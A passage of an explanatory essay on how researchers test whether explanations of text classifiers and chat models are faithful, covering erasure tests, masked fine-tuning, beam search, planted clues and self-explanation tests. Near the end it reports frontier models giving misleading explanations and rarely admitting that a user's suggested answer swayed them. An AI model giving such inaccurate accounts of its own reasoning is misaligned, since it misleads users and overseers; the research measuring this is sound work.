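This also deals with class leakage. The tester still uses the correct label to decide what to mask, but the model was trained only on random masks, so it can't have learned to infer the label from the pattern of masks.

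Madsen and colleagues tested nine importance measures: the gradient with two norms; signed and absolute versions of each of input times gradient, integrated gradient and leave-one-out; and beam search. The table shows most of the results for RoBERTa-base on SST2, a version of the film-review sentences, with the Recursive ROAR scores for comparison. ACU is in percentage points and RACU in percent.

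| Importance measure | ACU | RACU | RACU under Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 12.2 | 40.4 | 26.1 |
| Input times gradient, absolute | 7.1 | 23.5 | 18.6 |
| Input times gradient, signed | −3.7 | −12.2 | – |
| Integrated gradient, absolute | 13.7 | 45.3 | 32.9 |
| Integrated gradient, signed | 31.8 | 105.6 | – |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 54.9 | – |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 171.3 | – |
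| Beam search | 56.4 | 187.3 | – |

RACU treats performance with everything masked as the lowest possible, but signed measures can push a model below that. Suppose a positive review reads "the plot is thin but the acting is superb". An absolute measure might mask both "thin" and "superb", so the model can only guess. A signed measure masks "superb" and keeps "thin", so the model confidently predicts "negative". On SST2, guessing is right about 51% of the time. The scores in the table imply that average accuracy across all masking levels was about 81% with random masks, 30% with signed leave-one-out and 25% with beam search.

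For this reason Madsen and colleagues also report ACU, the area before the division. The division can badly distort comparisons between datasets. Beam search scored a RACU of 399.7 on RTE, a small set of sentence pairs, and 187.3 on SST2, although its ACU was lower on RTE (51.3 against 56.4). On RTE, performance under random masking was never far above the fully masked level, so the divisor was only about 13 points, compared with 30 on SST2. However, ACU can't be compared between models with different levels of performance.

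Madsen and colleagues regard 100% as the ceiling for absolute measures, but absolute input times gradient scored 101.2% on bAbI-3. With 10% steps, an explanation that cut performance straight to the fully masked level would score only about 85% on this dataset, so masking guided by this measure must have pushed performance below that level. This is possibly because the model picks a wrong answer from what remains of a partly masked story, but gives the most common answer when everything is masked. A score near 100% therefore doesn't mean that an explanation is nearly perfect.

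Signed input times gradient did worse than random masking on SST2, while its absolute version did better. Its scores were informative in size but apparently not in sign. Madsen and colleagues found this curious because integrated gradient, whose signed version did well, is essentially an average of the same quantity.

### Why the comparison with Recursive ROAR is weak

In a blog post, Madsen, in *How Do We Explain AI and Ensure the Explanation Is True?*, describes the new explanations as two to five times more accurate than before. The scores for absolute integrated gradient with RoBERTa-base show that this depends on the dataset:

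| Dataset | Recursive ROAR | Masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 12.5 | 52.1 |
| Diabetes | 26.1 | 90.5 |
| bAbI-1 | 48.2 | 93.7 |
| bAbI-2 | 42.0 | 98.3 |
| bAbI-3 | −27.9 | 100.9 |
| SST / SST2 | 32.9 | 45.3 |
| SNLI | 56.7 | 62.3 |
| IMDB | 35.1 | 35.4 |

The gains are large for medical records and artificial stories, but small or absent for the other three. The change on bAbI-3 supports the suspicion that leakage had distorted the old score.

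Even the large gains are hard to interpret. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the two tests measure different models and that only Recursive ROAR is affected by leakage. They also suggest that masked fine-tuning makes a model more robust, and that gradients may explain robust models better. The higher scores could therefore come from a better test or from a model that is easier to explain.

For the film sentences, the 2022 experiments of Madsen and colleagues also used less training data than the 2024 ones (6,579 texts compared with 53,879), although the later paper shows both results in the same row. The earlier experiments measured performance with macro-F1 and the later ones with accuracy. Always guessing the same label scores 33% on macro-F1 and 51% on accuracy. RACU divides by an area that depends on this baseline score, so the gradient's rise from 26.1 to 40.4 doesn't measure improvement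 alone.

### Searching for the best explanation

Since the new test is cheap, we can search for the explanation that scores highest on it. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, proposed doing this for a quantity called comprehensiveness:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(x)-f(\tilde{x}^{(l)})\big]$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens, $f$ is the model's score for the label, and $\tilde{x}^{(l)}$ is the text without its $l$ most important tokens. The best explanation is the order of removing tokens that makes the score fall as far and as early as possible.

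Trying every order is impossible for all but the shortest texts, so Zhou and Shah use beam search. It tries each token as the first to remove and keeps the best $B$ candidates. It then extends each candidate with every remaining token, keeps the best $B$ again, and repeats this until every token is ranked. In "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", removing any one of the three adjectives may change nothing, so leave-one-out can miss all of them. Beam search also tests removing tokens together, so it can detect that the adjectives matter in combination.

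The search takes about $B \times T^2$ runs of the model for a text of $T$ tokens, where $B$ is the number of candidates kept. Madsen and colleagues kept 10, which means up to 4,000 runs for a text of 20 tokens and 2.5 million for one of 500. On bAbI-2 with RoBERTa-base, the search took almost 21 hours, compared with 39 minutes for leave-one-out. They couldn't run it on IMDB, bAbI-3, Anemia or Diabetes, the four datasets with the longest texts.

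Beam search doesn't always find the best order, since it may discard a candidate that would have turned out well. On BoolQ, it scored 261.4, lower than the 323.1 for signed leave-one-out. This may also be because the search maximizes the fall in the model's score for each text, while the test counts how many labels the model gets right.

### Is the test circular?

Leave-one-out and the erasure test both mask tokens and measure how much worse the model does. Beam search goes further and optimizes almost the same quantity that the test measures. As expected, these methods score best, and one can object that they do so because they resemble the test.

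Zhou and Shah prove that leave-one-out gets the best possible result on two existing faithfulness metrics because of how those metrics work. They also point out that anyone can turn an explanation method into a metric on which that method scores best, by scoring other explanations on how close they are to it. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found that Input Marginalization, a method that replaces tokens with words suggested by a language model, had done well on a deletion test that was biased towards it. Using six metrics and three datasets, they found no evidence that it was better than leave-one-out. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that researchers should work on the flaws in unreliable tests instead of trying to improve their scores on them.

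The reply is that the erasure test defines a token as important if masking it hurts the model. Under that definition, a method that finds the most damaging masks is finding the right answer rather than cheating. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who accepts the metric would use a different method.

This works if we want to know which words the model's answer depends on when some of them are hidden. It doesn't show that the explanation captures everything we might mean by the model's reasoning. Zhou and Shah's experiments suggest that this distinction matters. Beam search scored 0.740 on comprehensiveness, and the gradient scored 0.327. Zhou and Shah then gave the training reviews random labels and added a sentence that revealed the label, so that they knew which words a successful model had to use. When both labels had such sentences, 70% of the gradient's top words were the right ones, compared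 with 67% for beam search. Beam search did better than the gradient in most of their other tests with planted words, but its lead was less consistent than on comprehensiveness, which it had optimized.

The 2024 results also show that a method resembling the test doesn't always score best. Absolute leave-one-out scored below the plain gradient on IMDB (39.8 against 47.8) and on Anemia (49.2 against 62.1), probably because masking one token in a long text changes little. Only the signed versions of the masking-based methods are consistently the most faithful, though Madsen and colleagues conclude this about masking-based methods in general. The ranking of gradient methods against each other is better evidence of faithfulness, since none of them uses masks to compute its scores.

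### What masked fine-tuning can't settle

Madsen and colleagues say that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful. They can't test this by measuring the same explanations on a model without masked fine-tuning, because masked texts are out-of-distribution for that model, which makes the scores invalid. They rely instead on the comparison with Recursive ROAR and on the theoretical argument that leave-one-out and beam search should work better on a model fine-tuned on masked inputs, since both compute their scores by masking tokens.

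No one can prove that masked texts are in-distribution. MaSF can reject that assumption, but a text that passes may still be unusual in a way the test doesn't detect. Madsen and colleagues recommend checking with several methods, although few suitable ones exist for neural networks.

The most practical limitation is that developers have to choose the method before they train the model. A company with a classifier already in use can fine-tune a new one with masks, but the results will apply only to the new one. Madsen and colleagues accept that this is a significant drawback, but argue that developers increasingly have to plan for explanations anyway because of laws such as the European Union's rules on automated decisions.

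## Choosing a test and checking its verdict

The right test depends mainly on how much control the tester has over the model. For example, a hospital might want to know whether it can trust the words a classifier highlights in patient records.

If the hospital hasn't trained the classifier yet, it can use masked fine-tuning and run the erasure test on the finished model. The result shows whether an importance measure finds words that this particular model depends on. Leave-one-out and similar measures may score well partly because they resemble the test, so the hospital should also check them in a way that doesn't involve masking.

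If the classifier is already in use and the hospital can't change it, the MaSF check comes first, because Madsen and colleagues found that masked texts sometimes pass it even after ordinary fine-tuning. If the masked texts pass, the hospital can try the erasure test on the deployed model itself. Otherwise, it has to test a copy, either by retraining it repeatedly with Recursive ROAR or by fine-tuning it once with random masks. Random masks take much less computation, but with either method the result applies to the copy, which may rely on different words to predict the same labels.

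If the hospital can reach its chat model only through prompts, it has no access to gradients or activations. It can still ask the model to explain an answer, edit the text based on that explanation, and ask the question again. It can also check whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. These tests show whether the explanation fits the model's behaviour, but not how the model produced its answer.

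### Planting a known clue

Nobody can write an answer key for explanations of an ordinary model, but a tester can create a model for which part of the key is known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this by teaching classifiers an artificial clue:

1. Invent a clue that never occurs in the original texts, such as one special token for "negative" and another for "positive".
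2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the clue at random positions and set each label to match the clue, whatever the text says. Add these copies to the original data, which makes the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on texts that all contain the clue. The model trained on mixed data should get nearly all of them right, and the other should do no better than chance.
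5. Rank the tokens with each importance measure and count how many of the clue's tokens come out on top.

Step 4 makes the key trustworthy. The models trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7%, while the others scored 50%, so the clue must have determined the answers.

Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of clue. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In another, that token determines the label only if a second special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label, and neither token alone indicates it. The table shows the percentage of clue tokens that each measure ranked at the top for film reviews. BERT is a pre-trained language model similar to RoBERTa, and the LSTM is a two-way network like the BiLSTM in Madsen's experiments. In this table, integrated gradient starts from the mask placeholder.

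| Dataset and clue | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, input times gradient | BERT, gradient | BERT, input times gradient | BERT, integrated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single token | 95 | 100 | 99 | 29 | 71 |
| SST2, token in context | 50 | 76 | 99 | 58 | 58 |
| SST2, ordered pair | 51 | 92 | 100 | 31 | 71 |
| IMDB, single token | 100 | 100 | 99 | 59 | 99 |
| IMDB, token in context | 50 | 35 | 87 | 35 | 62 |
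| IMDB, ordered pair | 52 | 81 | 96 | 50 | 61 |

In the test by Bastings and colleagues, input times gradient mostly did better than the plain gradient for the LSTM, but the gradient was far ahead for BERT. Recursive ROAR had produced the same reversal on film reviews, with input times gradient ahead for the BiLSTM and the gradient ahead for RoBERTa. The two tests have different weaknesses. Bastings and colleagues don't mask the important words or retrain on the result, so class leakage can't affect their scores, and Recursive ROAR uses no artificial clues. A fault in one test is therefore unlikely to explain why both found that faithfulness depends on the model.

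The agreement doesn't extend to every measure. In Madsen's experiments, integrated gradient beat the plain gradient on film reviews with RoBERTa, but with BERT it never beat the plain gradient at finding planted clues and usually did much worse. The settings matter too. When Bastings and colleagues started integrated gradient from zero, as Madsen had, it did no better than input times gradient on BERT. Anyone choosing a measure should therefore rely on these papers' general conclusion rather than their rankings.

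Madsen objects that a measure may find planted clues and still miss the words a model relies on in ordinary text. The table supports this objection, because for the LSTM on IMDB, input times gradient found every single-token clue but scored only 35% when the clue needed a second token. If success doesn't carry over from one kind of planted clue to another, we have little reason to assume it carries over to ordinary reviews, where many words contribute a little. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that other shortcuts might give different results.

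The test is most useful when the tester suspects a particular kind of clue. For example, sentiment models trained on IMDB have learned to ignore most of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A developer worried about this could plant a clue made of several tokens in a fixed order and use whichever measure best finds it. This requires training a new model, so for a classifier already in use, the result again applies to a copy.

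### Criticism of erasure and retraining

The main outside criticism of ROAR is that the pattern of masks can reveal the label. Rong and colleagues looked for signs of this by reversing the order in which features are removed. Removing the most important features first should lower the model's accuracy quickly, while removing the least important first should hardly lower it. If the test works, both orders should rank explanation methods in roughly the same way. For eight methods on small photographs, the two rankings had almost no correlation (−0.01).

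The correlation rose to 0.61 when Rong and colleagues filled the gaps from neighbouring pixels. Retraining became almost unnecessary, because the rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 in one order and 0.94 in the other. Testing one explanation method took 33 seconds without retraining, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. They call their version ROAD, for "remove and debias", and it remains in use for images. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), for instance, uses it to guard against leakage.

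ROAD has no simple equivalent for text because a missing word can't be estimated by averaging its neighbours, as a missing pixel usually can. A language model could suggest a replacement, but if it fills the gap in "the film was ___" with "great", it may restore the clue that the tester wanted to remove. Masked fine-tuning avoids this problem by leaving the masks visible and relying on random masks in training to prevent leakage.

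Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) arrived at a similar solution in *F-Fidelity*. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed share. During the test, they remove a random selection of the top-ranked features but never exceed that share, so the copy isn't given nearly empty inputs. They use the same fine-tuned copy to test all explanation methods.

Zheng and colleagues compared tests by adding more and more noise to a reasonable explanation. A good test should rank the noisier versions lower. For one explanation method on photographs, ROAR ranked the versions in almost exactly the reverse order, while F-Fidelity got the order mostly right. This is strong evidence against ROAR on images, where leakage is known to be severe.

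The evidence from language is much weaker. With an LSTM on SST2 and BoolQ, F-Fidelity recovered the correct order almost perfectly, but so did a plain erasure test without fine-tuning, so these results give no reason to prefer F-Fidelity to plain erasure on text. Zheng and colleagues didn't include ROAR in this comparison, so we don't know whether it fails there. The task may also have been too easy, because spotting an explanation with a fifth of its scores replaced by noise is probably easier than telling two competing importance measures apart.

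Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious alternative in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*. They combine existing perturbation tests into a single criterion that accounts for the non-linear way a model maps inputs to outputs. They apply it to language, images and tables, and to explanations that don't rank tokens, such as sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into simpler features. Someone who only needs to compare importance measures for a text classifier can use the more direct erasure test.

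### Asking a chat model about itself

Chat models can explain their own answers in fluent sentences. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, looked for a way to check these self-explanations using prompts alone. For film reviews, the test works as follows:

1. Ask the model for the sentiment of a review, and allow "neutral" and "unknown" as answers. Keep only the reviews it classifies correctly.
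2. Ask it to list the words without which nobody could determine the sentiment.
3. Replace those words with a marker for redacted text.
4. Open a fresh session and ask the original question about the redacted review. The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify it.

In one variant, the model redacts the words itself, and in another it makes a small edit that should reverse its answer. The fresh session matters most for the edits, since within the same conversation the model could give the new answer simply because the tester had just asked for it.

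Madsen and colleagues tried this on Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. No kind of explanation was reliable across tasks. With the largest Llama 2 model, edits worked only for film reviews, and lists of words worked only for simple stories and one set of sentence pairs. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the method.

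Unlike the erasure test, it has no random baseline, so a model that redacts most of a review would probably pass even if it chose the words badly. Madsen and colleagues noticed that redacting everything would count as faithful, although they didn't see models do it. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) deal with this problem by comparing only explanations that change the same number of words.

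Doi and colleagues also trained models to pass the test. They used leave-one-out to find the most influential word in each text and taught the models to give that word as their explanation. For the larger of their two models, the share of one-word explanations that passed on short sentiment texts rose from 14% to 26%. This could just reflect the similarity between leave-one-out and the test, since both redact words. Training on one style of explanation also improved the others, which is a better sign, and Madsen and colleagues had proposed this kind of check in 2024. But the scores stayed low, some combinations got worse, and the models were based on Llama 2.

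Model size makes a large difference for edits. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits reversed its own answer about 4% of the time, and the largest's did so about 89% of the time. Across all settings, each doubling in size added roughly 12 percentage points to the reversal rate.

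They also found a clear case in which more plausible explanations were less faithful. The largest Qwen model's edits reversed its answer on 94% of film reviews. When they asked it to name the important words before editing, its edits more closely matched the words that people had marked, but reversed its answer on only 83% of reviews.

Even a high success rate is limited evidence of faithfulness, because a model that can write a positive review can turn any negative one positive, whichever words led to its original answer. The edit is informative only if it is small. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a trade-off between changing the answer and keeping the edit small. Models readily produce edits that change the answer, but these are often too large to explain much.

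### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid redaction altogether. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Suppose a model says whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Other language models then predict its answer for a real patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. They make one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

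$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions, and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, that is a quarter of the possible gain, so NSG is 25%.

This method meets one of Madsen's requirements particularly well, since the model receives only ordinary inputs. It also requires only the model's answers, so a tester could adapt it to a deployed classifier. Madsen and colleagues had doubts about this type of test because observers might rely on their own knowledge of the world instead of the explanation. Comparing observers' predictions with and without the explanation largely addresses this concern.

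Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. NSG was between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations helped. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information about the model itself, not just sensible arguments for the answer.

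But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the women were in the car's path instead, it swerved into the men despite this principle. A user who saw only the average score would not have known that this explanation was misleading.

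More recent models also do badly at reporting outside influence on their answers. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models factual questions with a user's suggested answer, and asked them whether they had relied on it. They then asked each question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had agreed with the user but gave that answer at most once without it. Removing a suggestion leaves a normal question, so the problem of unfamiliar inputs hardly arises.

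Nine of the models acknowledged influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but also credited the user in 23% of cases where the suggestion had made no difference. Zhou and colleagues averaged the accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, so guessing would score 50%. No frontier model scored above 66%. Training on examples labelled by the removal test raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 49% to 86%. Training it to mention the influence in its reasoning didn't help, because it never mentioned the influence in its final answer.

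These findings are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues. An explanation can describe how a model weighs a patient's symptoms and still omit that the user's opinion changed its answer. Someone who needs to know about a specific influence should test for it directly.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations, because a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer. These are good reasons not to treat self-explanations as reports of what happened inside the model. They are less convincing against tests of behaviour, which don't assume that the model can observe itself. Self-explanations also have an advantage over explanations from other models, which suggests that the model has some relevant information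 about itself.

### Do explanations need a new paradigm?

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, argue that both established approaches have failed. Intrinsic explanations usually cover only part of a model. Attention weights are easy to read, for example, but the network that feeds them is not. Neural module networks split a question into steps with names such as "find" and "filter", but each step is itself a neural network that may do something else. Companies also rarely have the expertise to build models that explain themselves in this way.

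Researchers keep proposing post-hoc methods that others then show to be unfaithful. Madsen and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that no importance measure can be faithful in every situation. They argue that without guarantees, nobody would recognize a faithful method if one appeared.

The strongest argument for the intrinsic approach comes from models that are simple throughout, such as small decision trees and linear regressions. Their explanation is the whole computation, so the criticism of attention doesn't apply. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that such models need not perform worse than black-box models, which she considers too risky for high-stakes decisions. Her argument is persuasive for a table of patient measurements but harder to accept for free text, where simple models rarely perform as well as pre-trained ones.

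Defenders of post-hoc methods can reply that a method doesn't have to work everywhere to be useful. The gradient found at least 99% of the planted tokens for BERT in most of the tests by Bastings and colleagues. The theoretical results rule out a general guarantee, but a method can still pass a test on one model and task. In some fields, users can also check an explanation independently. Drug researchers use importance measures to find promising regions in genetic sequences and then run experiments, so a wrong explanation mostly wastes their time.

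Madsen and colleagues propose three alternatives: training a model so that a chosen explanation method becomes faithful, training it so that faithfulness is easy to measure, and training it to explain itself. Masked fine-tuning is an example of the second. It departs less from the post-hoc approach than the word "paradigm" suggests, because the explanations still come from gradients or leave-one-out. But the tester can now find out which of these methods work on the model in question, which removes much of the complaint about missing guarantees.

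Training for faithful explanations carries a risk similar to class leakage. In some systems trained this way, one network selects the important words and another predicts the label from them. The selecting network can learn to encode the label in its choice of words. The prediction then looks well explained, but the network that was supposed to explain the decision actually made it.
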